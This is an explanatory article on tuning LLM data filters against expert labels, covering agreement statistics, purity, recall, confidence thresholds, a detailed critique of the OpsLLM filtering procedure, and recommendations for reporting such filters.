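# Using a language model to filter data, tuned against expert labels

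## What is an LLM data filter, and why tune it against expert labels?

An LLM data filter is a large language model that decides which items enter a dataset. An item may be a question with its answer, a web page, a labelled sentence, or anything else short enough for the model to read. A prompt gives the model written criteria (the rule set, or rubric), the model returns a verdict on each item, and a program keeps only the accepted items. Any language model prompted to assess items against written criteria is a judge, and a filter is a judge whose verdict determines whether an item stays in the dataset. Research groups use these filters on training data for other models and on the benchmarks that test them.

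Models are used to filter data because there is often too much to check by hand. In *OpsLLM*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a training set of about 14,400 question-and-answer pairs from software manuals, websites and forums, and considered manual checking impractical at the scale of their raw material. Two experts each spent eight hours labelling a sample of 1,000 pairs, or about half a minute per pair. At that rate, a million pairs would take each expert roughly four working years. Harder items take longer. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) needed an estimated 200 person-hours for about 5,000 comments on students' programs, or a little over two minutes per comment.

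### Origins in 2023

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave grading by language models its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and compared it systematically with human grading. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six chatbots' answers to 80 two-turn questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 85 percent of first-turn votes, while the human raters agreed with one another on 81 percent. Including ties, the figures were 66 and 63 percent.

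In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used an LLM judge to filter Alpaca, a Stanford training set of 52,002 instructions with machine-written answers, many of them wrong or irrelevant. ChatGPT scored each answer for accuracy from 0 to 5, and they kept the 9,229 items that scored at least 4.5. A model trained on those items did better than one trained on the full set in most of their comparisons. They chose the 4.5 threshold by looking at the histogram of scores. They didn't check it against expert labels, so they couldn't tell how many of the items they kept an expert would also have kept.

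### The judge's own standard

A model told to keep only correct answers may apply a much laxer standard of "correct" than an expert would. Jain and colleagues asked 14 models, the newest from 2025, to mark comments on faulty Python programs as valid or invalid, and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. Most of the models accepted over 96 percent of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25 percent of the invalid ones. These mistakes had little effect on overall accuracy because only about 7.5 percent of the comments were invalid.

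Such a filter does little. Suppose 925 of 1,000 comments are valid, and the judge accepts 96 percent of the valid ones and rejects 25 percent of the rest. It agrees with the experts on about 907 comments, fewer than the 925 that a program accepting everything would agree on. The judge lets through about 56 of the 75 invalid comments, so 94 percent of the comments it keeps are valid, up from 92.5 percent with no filter.

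A stronger model does not reliably close the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected a larger share of the invalid comments in that experiment than any other model (53.5 percent), but it also accepted the smallest share of the valid ones (83.8 percent). *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested more recent judges and found that Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 matched the votes of chatbot users better than the larger Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did. The paper adds that this makes Haiku's preferences closer to those voters', which is different from being more correct. A filter needs to match the people whose standard counts, and a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it will do so. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025) compared 11 models with human ratings on 20 datasets and found that reliability varied with the property being judged and the raters' expertise. It recommends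 validating a judge against human judgments before using it.

Expert labels are needed because the cheaper alternative, rewording the rules until several judges agree, can leave the judges no closer to the experts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a test with five judges from three providers, in which an editor model rewrote the parts of each rubric that the judges disputed most. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with expert ratings, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with the experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria set in advance.

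### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a beekeeping association has 50,000 question-and-answer pairs from old forums and wants to keep those that an experienced beekeeper would call correct and useful. Its rules require an answer to address the question, mention climate where the advice depends on it, and not recommend a banned treatment. Experienced beekeepers label 500 pairs by these rules. The association sets aside 200 of them as a held-out set, to be used only for one final test. It uses the other 300, the seed set, to compare the judge's verdicts with the experts', reword the rules where the two disagree, and decide how confident the judge must be before its verdict counts. The reworded rules will usually fit those 300 pairs better than new ones, so the final test needs pairs that influenced no decision.

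On the held-out set, the tuned judge and the experts compare as follows.

| | Experts: keep | Experts: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: keep | 96 | 32 | 128 |
| Judge: reject | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The agreement rate is the share of pairs to which the judge and the experts give the same label, here (96 + 48) / 200, or 72 percent. Purity, which machine-learning papers call precision, is the share of kept pairs that the experts consider good, 96 of 128, or 75 percent. Recall is the share of good pairs that the filter keeps, 96 of 120, or 80 percent. Since 60 percent of the original pairs were good, the filter raised purity by 15 points, but it also discarded a fifth of the good pairs.

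The judge can also mark each verdict as high or low confidence. A confidence gate then acts only on verdicts that reach a threshold, here "high", and defers the rest. If 120 of the 200 verdicts pass, coverage, the share of items the filter decides, is 60 percent. Those 120 verdicts include 80 acceptances, and the experts approve 72 of them, so purity rises to 90 percent. Recall depends on what happens to the 80 deferred pairs, of which 36 are good. If the association discards them all, recall drops to 60 percent. If the beekeepers read them all and judge them correctly, recall rises to 90 percent, but in the full collection that means reading 20,000 pairs.

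Real tables can be just as lopsided. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) used GPT-5 Nano to filter facts taken from company filings, statutes and patents for a benchmark of search systems. Researchers in language processing then checked 240 of the filter's decisions, half acceptances and half rejections. Of the 120 facts the filter had kept, 112 were good, a purity of 93 percent. Of the 120 it had rejected, 51 were also good, so the agreement rate across all 240 was only 75 percent. Cho and Lee accept the loss of good facts because a flawed question damages a benchmark more than a missing one.

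The paper treats "fail" as the positive class, so the 57.5 percent precision it reports for this stage is the share of rejections that were correct. This doesn't contradict the purity figure, which describes acceptances. Anyone comparing published filters has to check which class the figures describe. Sampling equal numbers of acceptances and rejections doesn't affect purity, but the agreement rate and recall would change if the filter normally accepts much more or much less than half of its input.

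### Filtering is harder than scoring

The beekeepers' judge looks far better if the association only wants to know what share of its pairs is good. The experts accepted 60 percent of the 200 pairs, and the judge accepted 64 percent. The judge got 56 pairs wrong, but its 32 wrong acceptances and 24 wrong rejections nearly cancel in the total.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to remove the remaining error. Let θ be the true share of good items and *p* the share that the judge accepts. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the judge accepts a good item (its sensitivity, the same quantity as recall), and *q*₀ the probability that it rejects a bad one (its specificity). Accepted items are either good ones rightly accepted or bad ones wrongly accepted, so

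*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

The labelled pairs give *q*₁ = 96/120 = 0.8 and *q*₀ = 48/80 = 0.6. If the judge then accepts 32,000 of the 50,000 pairs, *p* is 0.64 and the formula gives 0.6, or 30,000 good pairs. Because the two rates come from only 200 labels, the estimate has a margin of error, for which Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval. The formula doesn't identify which accepted pairs are bad, so about 8,000 bad pairs remain among the 32,000 in the filtered dataset.

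Averaging also helps when judges compare whole systems. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) point out in *JuStRank* that a judge with mediocre verdicts on single answers can still rank chatbots accurately, unless its errors fall unevenly across them. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) reports a similar result for mathematics. Judges that were often over 80 percent accurate on single comparisons ranked models consistently, but they were too unreliable for anyone to depend on one verdict.

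Han and Kim's study shows both the benefit and the limit of averaging. Their five judges had a median kappa of 0.22 with the users' votes (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). The figure is probably low partly because of noise in the votes, since each comparison had only one voter. Even so, Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each picked the same winner as the voters in 22 of 23 contests between systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion in 14 contests and was right in seven. Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's systems, and averaging more verdicts does not remove that kind of bias.

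Even random errors in a filter don't cancel out, because a bad item it wrongly accepts stays in the dataset regardless of what it wrongly rejects. Systematic errors do further damage by changing the dataset's composition. The *AlpaGasus* filter removed 82 percent of all items but 88 percent of those about coding, leaving 85 out of 718, and Chen and colleagues blame this for the relative weakness at coding of the model trained on the filtered data. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the 16 automated quality filters it examined were more likely to keep White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia, than African American Language. It classed 0.0009 percent of documents as African American Language in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered strictly for educational content, compared with 0.18 percent in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. The two corpora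 also differ in other ways, so filtering may not account for the whole gap.

Computing recall separately for each kind of item would reveal either distortion, provided that the experts' sample contains enough items of that kind. Purity can stay high despite these distortions, since every item that remains may be good.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

He and colleagues call their filtering stage "Knowledge Calibration", meaning that they revise the rules after comparing the model's verdicts with expert labels. "Tuning" is a less ambiguous word for this, because in statistics and machine learning calibration is a property of confidence scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition, which is that a calibrated model is right as often as its confidence implies. For example, 80 percent of the answers it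 gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. The beekeepers' judge was right on 100 of its 120 high-confidence verdicts, or 83 percent. If it had given each one 95 percent confidence, it would have been overconfident, but the gate would still have passed the same 120 verdicts.

A filter can be well tuned even if its confidence scores are badly calibrated, because a threshold works as long as the scores rank verdicts by how likely they are to be right. If every score is too high by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, and choosing the threshold on the seed set corrects for the shift. Calibrated scores can also be useless for filtering. A judge that gives every verdict a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its correct verdicts from its mistakes.

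A team that sets the confidence threshold at 0.95 and expects five errors in a hundred may get a different error rate if the model's scores are miscalibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list data filtering among the practices that select examples by confidence, and warn that miscalibrated scores will select the wrong ones. They also checked the public reports on nine recent model families and found that none gave calibration figures, so a team has to measure calibration on its own labelled items.

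## How does the whole procedure run, from first rules to filtered corpus?

*OpsLLM*, by He and colleagues, documents most steps of its filter, so readers can follow one case from the first rules to the finished dataset. OpsLLM is a family of three language models for software operations, the work of configuring, monitoring and repairing running computer systems. The team, from Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba Cloud, made them by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on questions and answers about that work.

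Most of the raw material came from operations websites, software documentation, resolved questions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and six existing datasets. A conversion tool turned the web pages and documentation into question-and-answer pairs, so the filter had to catch both bad text and good text that had been converted badly.

### Labelling the seed set

The team drew 1,000 pairs by weighted sampling across the sources, and two experts independently marked each pair as high or low quality. The first rule set, *R*₀, was coarse and covered a pair's relevance to operations, its technical specificity and the detail of its answer. The experts' labels agreed with a kappa of 0.89, and they settled their disagreements by discussion to give each pair one label. Each expert spent eight hours labelling, one hour comparing and discussing, and one hour checking consistency and writing up,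 for a total of 20 person-hours.

The kappa of 0.89 measures how similarly two people applied the rules and does not involve the judge. Papers on filters often report this kind of agreement most prominently, and it is easy to misread. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of efficient data-science code built from forum posts, reports that two authors labelled 385 random items for each filtering stage, with kappas of 0.93 for questions and 0.71 for answers. Those figures appear to measure the two authors' agreement with each other, so they would not show how often the filter agreed with either of them.

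### Running the judge and editing the rules

The judge was the September 2025 version of Qwen-Max. For each seed pair, it returned a verdict (Accept or Reject) and a confidence level (High or Medium). It was instructed to use High only for verdicts with a clear rationale grounded in the rules. The gate either requires High or allows both levels, so there is no threshold to adjust, and all the tuning was done by changing the rules.

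After each run, the team looked at the seed pairs on which the judge had low confidence and those it had accepted although the experts had marked them as low quality. They then made the rules more concrete in response. One edit prohibited answers that consist only of a link. A judge with coarse rules could reasonably accept a link to the right page of a database manual, because the link is relevant and the page is detailed, but a model trained on that answer would learn only the link. Another edit required consistent language, presumably to exclude pairs that mix languages.

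This routine does not review confident wrong rejections. If the judge rejects a good pair with high confidence, the pair belongs to neither group, so the team has no prompt to ask which rule was too strict. Both of the edits above tighten the rules, and the routine would not show whether the tighter rules discard one kind of good pair more often than the others.

The experts labelled the pairs under *R*₀, but the judge eventually applied a later version of the rules. This is harmless as long as the edits only spell out what the experts were already doing. If an edit decides a question the experts never considered, their labels can't show whether they would agree with it.

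Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, avoid this problem by finishing the rules first. They built judges that grade chatbots' answers about the news, for instance by classifying the sources an answer cites. When experts persistently disagreed about a standard, the team rewrote it until the experts could apply it consistently. The team then kept the standards unchanged and adjusted only the judges to match the experts' labels, so the meaning of the labels stayed the same. This takes more expert time at the start, before anyone knows which ambiguities will cause a model to make mistakes.

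### The stopping rule

He and colleagues stopped editing when a score on the seed set reached 95 percent. Let *N* be the number of seed pairs, *hᵢ* the experts' label for pair *i*, *vᵢ* the judge's verdict under the current rules *R*ₖ, and *cᵢ* its confidence. The stopping condition is

*A*(*R*ₖ) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1[*vᵢ* = *hᵢ* and *cᵢ* = High] ≥ 0.95,

where the term after the sum is 1 if both conditions in the brackets hold and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 seed pairs, at least 950 verdicts have to be both correct and highly confident. A correct verdict with medium confidence earns nothing.

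This joint score differs from accuracy among the high-confidence verdicts, which ignores all the others. The joint score equals that accuracy times coverage, which here means the share of verdicts with high confidence. Three invented judges, each run on 1,000 pairs, illustrate the difference.

| | High-confidence verdicts | Correct among them | Accuracy among them | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
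| Judge A | 800 | 792 | 99% | 79.2% |
| Judge B | 960 | 950 | 99% | 95.0% |
| Judge C | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 95.0% |

Judges A and B are equally accurate when confident, but A fails the test because it is confident too rarely. Judge C passes even though it makes 50 confident mistakes to A's eight. A could well be the better filter for a team that cares mainly about purity and has more raw text than it needs.

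The joint score is still a demanding test. A product of two shares can't exceed either of them, so a score of 95 percent means that coverage and accuracy among confident verdicts are both at least 95 percent on the seed set. A judge therefore can't pass by being confident and correct on only a few easy cases. The score's weakness is that coverage depends on the judge's own confidence ratings. A judge that marks every verdict High, as C does, gets 100 percent coverage, but its ratings then don't help distinguish reliable verdicts from unreliable ones.

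The joint score also doesn't determine the purity of what the filter keeps. Suppose that only 200 of the 1,000 seed pairs are good and that the judge makes 50 confident mistakes, the most the rule allows. The joint score is then 95 percent, whether the mistakes are wrong acceptances or wrong rejections. If all 50 are wrong acceptances, the filter keeps 250 pairs, of which 200 are good, so purity is 80 percent. If all 50 are wrong rejections, purity is 100 percent, but the filter loses a quarter of the good pairs.

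### Filtering the full corpus

The judge applied the final rules to the rest of the text, and the team kept only what it accepted with high confidence. The text sources yielded 14,431 pairs: 5,320 from documentation, 4,915 from Stack Overflow, 1,983 from websites and 2,213 from the existing datasets.

Another 596 items came from a separate process. The team deliberately caused faults, such as exhausted memory or lost network packets, in a demonstration web shop and recorded how the system behaved. A model then wrote a step-by-step diagnosis from the recordings. If it named the wrong cause, it had to try again. A second prompt checked the reasoning for logical consistency. Because the team had caused each fault, it knew the right diagnosis and didn't need expert labels to check the model's answer.

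The two processes together turned 65,753 collected samples into 15,027 training items, a yield of 23 percent. That figure covers both processes, so it isn't the tuned filter's acceptance rate. *DSEffi-Bench* gives counts before and after a single filter. GPT-5.4 rated benchmark tasks from 1 to 3 on four qualities, the team discarded any task that scored a 1 on any of them, and 2,301 candidates remained from 4,360 posts.

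About 6 percent of the OpsLLM corpus received medium confidence, but it is unclear whether this means 6 percent of all the pairs the judge assessed or only of those it accepted. If it means all the pairs, coverage was 94 percent, and the joint score on the corpus could not exceed 94 percent even if every confident verdict was correct. The filter would then have met the 95 percent standard on the seed set but missed it on the full corpus. Such a small drop would be unsurprising, because the team fitted the rules to the seed pairs, and weighted sampling can give the seed set a different mix of sources from the corpus. If the 6 percent refers only to acceptances, the medium-confidence acceptances would be a smaller share of all verdicts, and the figure would not show that the filter missed the standard on the corpus.

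### What the evaluation leaves untested

The 95 percent comes from the same 1,000 pairs that prompted the rule edits, and He and colleagues do not report agreement on held-out pairs. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns against reporting final quality on labels used this way.

A held-out test set can be small. Goldfarb and colleagues tuned their source judge on about 230 expert-labelled citations and tested it on about 150 others. It identified the type of source in the test citations with a precision of 86 percent and a recall of 79 percent, averaged over six types and weighted by frequency. The test set also revealed a weakness in the human labels that the tuning items had not shown. On whether a government controls the outlet, the two experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.93 on the tuning items but 0.69 on the test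 items. The second figure is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 0.52 to 0.83, because state-controlled outlets were rare in the test set.

He and colleagues also don't report the purity of the accepted pairs. The two experts could have estimated it by labelling a random sample of the 14,431 text pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Labelling 300 pairs would have taken each expert about two and a half hours at the speed of their first round.

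The paper's evidence for the quality of the data is the performance of the trained models, and part of that evidence depends on the filter. One test, "Mid", has 500 multiple-choice questions made from pairs that the models had not seen in training but that had passed the same filter. If the filter lets through a certain kind of wrong answer, that kind can appear in both the training data and the answer key, and a model that has learned the error is marked correct. Any kind of good question that the filter tends to reject will be scarce in both. The test also left little room for improvement. The three Qwen2.5 models scored between 97.0 and 98.8 percent before the extra training, and the OpsLLM versions answered three to six more of the 500 questions correctly.

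On OpsEval, an outside benchmark of 1,945 IT operations questions that is independent of the filter, the small, medium and large models gained 0.2, 5.7 and 11.9 percentage points. The largest gain calls for some caution, because an earlier version of the paper gave the large model 79.9 percent on this benchmark and the current version gives it 88.7. He and colleagues take the gains as evidence for the quality and breadth of their dataset. But they compared models with and without the additional training, so the results can't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of having operations data at all. They also removed one source of data at a time and found that the text sources improved question answering. Measuring the filter's contribution would require a model trained on the unfiltered pairs, which the comparison doesn't include.

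### What a complete report of a filter should contain

Gaps like these are common. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used judges in multilingual work, and its tables show that ten papers never compared the judge with human or reference labels. Several recent guides list what researchers should publish about judges and automatic annotators. The following recommendations apply that advice to a filter and add what the OpsLLM case lacks.

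- Who labelled the items, how the team chose them, what expertise they had, how far they agreed and how they settled disagreements. The multilingual survey's checklist adds pay, conflicts of interest and competence in each language concerned.
- How many items they labelled, how the team sampled them, and which items it used for editing rules, for choosing between versions and for the final test. The annotation guide separates these uses into three stages that it calls Explore, Select and Evaluate.
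- The first and last rule sets in full, with a log of the versions between them. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* recommends recording the date, the prompt version and the agreement for each round.
- The judge's exact version, settings and prompt. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) also asks for the rules on ties and abstentions, which for a filter means what happens to the deferred items.
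- The full table of the judge's verdicts against the experts' labels on held-out items, from which readers can work out purity and recall for themselves. Imran and Zaman (2025), in *OLAF*, single out recall and the rate of wrongly discarded items as the measures for a model that screens data, because such a model can remove rare but important cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) asks for confidence intervals on the judge's sensitivity and specificity.
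- Coverage on the seed set, the held-out set and the full corpus, each time with a statement of what the percentage refers to.
- The number of items that enter and leave each stage, separately for each source.
- A check for changes in the judge. Imran and Zaman suggest keeping 50 to 100 items that at least two experts have labelled with a kappa of 0.6 or more, and running the judge on them again whenever the model, the prompt or the settings change.
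- A comparison with doing less. For the dataset, this means training the same model on an equally large unfiltered sample. For the judge, it means testing one that had no help from experts. Goldfarb and colleagues let two coding agents write their own rubrics from examples without expert labels. The resulting judges agreed with the experts on which sources were bad with kappas of 0.03 and 0.30, against 0.79 for the judge built on the experts' standards.

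## How is agreement with the experts measured, and how much is enough?

As the comments on students' programs showed, a judge can agree with the experts on most items and still reject few of the bad ones. Statistics that correct for chance expose part of this problem. Suppose experts label 900 of 1,000 items good and 100 bad. The judge accepts 860 of the good items and 50 of the bad ones.

| | Experts: good | Experts: bad | Total |
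|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: accept | 860 | 50 | 910 |
| Judge: reject | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The filter agrees with the experts on 91 percent of the 1,000 items, accepting 860 good ones and rejecting 50 bad ones. It accepts 910 items in total, of which 860 are good, so purity is 94.5 percent. A program that accepted everything would reach 90 percent on both measures. The filter still lets through 50 of the 100 bad items.

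### Correcting for chance

Two raters who accept most items will often agree even if they label at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with *p*ₑ, the agreement the two would reach by chance if each kept their own acceptance rate:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

In the table, the experts accept 90 percent of the items and the judge accepts 91 percent. By chance, both would accept 81.9 percent of the items (0.90 × 0.91) and both would reject 0.9 percent (0.10 × 0.09), so *p*ₑ is 0.828. Kappa is then 0.082 / 0.172, or 0.48, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

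Scott's pi uses the same formula but assumes that both raters share one acceptance rate *a*, the average of the two:

π = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), with *p*ₑ = *a*² + (1 − *a*)².

Pi is also 0.48 here, because the two acceptance rates are almost equal. It falls below kappa when they differ. If a judge accepts everything in a collection where half the items are good, kappa is 0 and pi is −0.33. Pi therefore counts a judge's excessive leniency as disagreement, while kappa corrects for chance using each rater's own acceptance rate. *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of chatbots' responses to health misinformation, used pi to measure agreement among three doctoral students' ratings and found values from 0.63 to 0.78.

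Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing labels and with ordered scales such as good, fair and poor. Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *From "Help" to Helpful*, define it as

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance. For two raters with complete yes-or-no labels, alpha is almost identical to pi unless the sample is very small.

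Some published kappas are actually agreement rates. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) filtered 102,329 conference papers, first by keyword and then with Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find those on AI safety or AI ethics. Two annotators checked 120 of the model's decisions. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of .925 between the annotators, and agreement with the model of .91 and .94. But the annotators agreed on 111 of the 120 examples, which is an agreement rate of .925. Kappa equals the agreement rate only if the raters agree on everything or the expected chance agreement is zero, and neither was true here.

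The true kappa depends on how many of the 120 papers the annotators accepted, which the paper doesn't report. If they accepted papers at about the rates the filter did at the same conferences, kappa would be about 0.84, still a strong result. If they had each accepted 90 percent, it would be 0.58.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) has a different mismatch in its comparison of agreement rates with kappas for 21 judges. On MT-Bench, the set of chatbot comparisons from 2023, a judge with 85 percent agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance probably explains the smaller part of it. The agreement rate leaves out comparisons that the human raters called a tie, and the kappa apparently includes them. If "first answer", "second answer" and "tie" were equally common, chance agreement would be one third,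 and 85 percent agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.78. The 66 percent that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included would correspond to 0.49.

This problem doesn't affect Norman and colleagues' comparison across benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers. A judge's published agreement on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

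Printing the full table of counts avoids most of these confusions. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write programs that analyse code, gives all four cells of the table for each of six comparisons between its judge and a majority of three annotators. Together, the counts give 92.7 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.85. Readers can also work out that the annotators confirmed 311 of the judge's 334 positive verdicts, or 93 percent.

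### How purity depends on the base rate

The base rate is the share of good items in the raw material, written θ as before. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of good items (*q*₁ = 0.9) and rejects 70 percent of bad ones (*q*₀ = 0.7). Dividing the good items it accepts by all the items it accepts gives

purity = *q*₁θ / [*q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)].

The same judge gives very different results on three collections.

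| Good items in the collection | Agreement rate | Kappa | Purity after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 0.47 | 96% |
| 50% | 80% | 0.60 | 75% |
| 20% | 74% | 0.42 | 43% |

The top and bottom rows have nearly the same kappa, but purity is 96 percent in one and 43 percent in the other. A kappa value therefore doesn't guarantee a given purity unless the base rate is known.

A team can instead start from the purity it needs and solve the formula for the share of bad items that the judge may accept. For a target purity *P*,

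1 − *q*₀ ≤ *q*₁θ(1 − *P*) / [*P*(1 − θ)].

How much agreement is enough depends mainly on what share of the raw collection is good. Suppose the filtered data must be 95 percent good and the judge must keep 90 percent of the good items. If 90 percent of the collection is good, the judge can accept up to 43 percent of the bad items. If half is good, it can accept up to 4.7 percent of the bad items, and if a fifth is good, only 1.2 percent.

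The labelled sample often has a different base rate from the corpus, sometimes on purpose. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, the judge marked about 79 percent of facts as supported by the meeting. An annotator who always answered "supported" would have agreed with the judge at that same rate. The team therefore sampled facts evenly across the judge's labels, which lowered the agreement from always answering "supported" to 50 percent.

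Balanced samples make it harder to get credit for guessing, but they also change the agreement rate. With equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, the judge of the 1,000 items would have scored about 75 percent instead of 91, although kappa would have moved only to 0.50. Weighting each group by its share of the whole collection recovers the collection's agreement rate. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), which classified articles about the US central bank, weighted a stratified sample this way, and agreement between the human and model majorities rose from 78.8 to 81 percent.

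The correction from Lee and colleagues described earlier also estimates the corpus's base rate from the judge's two rates and its acceptance rate. If the judge in the table accepts 42 percent of a collection, the estimated base rate is (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1), or 20 percent. This judge's raw acceptance rate overstates the share of good items when the true share is below 75 percent and understates it above that. The correction remains unbiased if the labelled sample and the corpus have different base rates, as long as the judge's two rates are the same in both.

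The corrected estimate can still be imprecise. For a very large corpus, its variance is approximately

[(1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²,

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of bad and good items that the experts labelled. With 160 bad and 40 good items, the estimate of 20 percent has a margin of about ±10 percentage points. If the 200 items are a random sample of the corpus, simply counting the good ones gives a margin of about ±5.5 points without any judge. A judge with both rates at 0.95 would reduce the margin to about ±3.4 points. Lee and colleagues accordingly work out the conditions under which their method is more precise than human labels alone.

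Other methods start from the experts' count and use the judge only to reduce the noise in that count. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a judge for this if the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels is below 0.2. The judge in the table's bottom row is just above that threshold, at about 0.24.

### Where the usual thresholds come from

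The best-known scale for kappa comes from a 1977 article by J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They introduced the bands for an example about neurologists' diagnoses and acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Researchers still use the labels. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), for instance, describes a kappa of 0.71 between its judge and six annotators as substantial.

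*Build an expert judge*, a guide from Google's Chrome for Developers, sets a pass mark of 0.61 for agreement among the experts themselves. If they score lower, it recommends that they revise the rules before anyone tunes the judge. The guide calls everything below 0.60 poor, including values that Landis and Koch called moderate.

Chrome for Developers recommends setting a judge's targets according to how serious each kind of mistake is. A judge that screens advertising slogans for toxicity should catch every toxic one, even if it sometimes blocks a harmless one. This approach suits a filter better than a minimum kappa, because kappa treats wrong acceptances and wrong rejections alike.

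### Experts as the reference point

Many studies compare the judge's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with one another. If two specialists often differ over what counts as a useful answer, the judge can't be expected to match either perfectly. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge's kappa was 0.71, only slightly lower than the human annotators' kappa of 0.76 with one another.

A judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other, although Chrome for Developers and *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* both treat agreement among humans as a ceiling for the judge. Suppose two experts each label 95 percent of items correctly and make their mistakes independently. With yes-or-no labels, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent, of items. A judge that made no mistakes would agree with each of them on 95 percent.

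In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a model and two human annotators labelled errors in AI agents' work. The annotators agreed with each other on 86.8 percent of labels, and the model agreed with them on 88.0 percent on average. The corresponding kappas were 0.47 and 0.54, but their confidence intervals overlapped. The model agreed with one annotator on 84.5 percent of labels and with the other on 91.5 percent. If the annotators disagreed because they applied different standards, a team building a filter has to decide which standard it wants.

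The model's agreement with each individual expert should be compared with the experts' agreement with one another. A majority vote removes some individual mistakes, so a model usually agrees better with the majority than with any one person. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 could replace people in judging matches between images and sentences. Its kappa with each of the three annotators was 0.57 to 0.61, below the 0.64 to 0.68 they reached with one another. Its kappa with their majority vote was 0.65, which would have made it look equal to them.

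Similar kappas can also come from different mistakes. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was the judge, classifying how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them. One question, with four possible labels, was what happened to the chatbot's original claim. On this question, the judge's kappa with an expert was 0.52, and two experts' kappa with each other was 0.54. The paper concludes that much of the difficulty lies in the labels themselves. But where the two experts agreed, the judge gave their label only 44.9 percent of the time, so it also failed on cases clear enough for the experts to agree on. When the four labels were reduced to "kept" and "dropped", this figure rose to 85.2 percent.

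It also matters which humans the model is compared with. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used texts from 14 published studies to compare models and crowd workers with human coders. The models' alpha with the coders averaged 0.33, and the crowd workers' averaged 0.20. A team choosing between the two would prefer the models, but an alpha of 0.33 would be too low for a filter meant to reproduce the coders' decisions.

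The experts may also be wrong. *Auto-Features* (2026) compared a model with human annotators who matched car features to lists of options. An audit found that most of the disagreements it examined came from people linking the wrong option or including features that the text only implied. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, also report evidence that human coding is not always the standard to approximate. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study items for which the criteria allow more than one reasonable rating. Scoring such items against a single "gold" label counts defensible answers as errors.

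It is therefore worth having an expert re-examine a sample of the disagreements without knowing which label came from the judge. If the experts' original labels were often wrong, the agreement rate understates the filter's accuracy.

### Raising agreement by discarding disputed items

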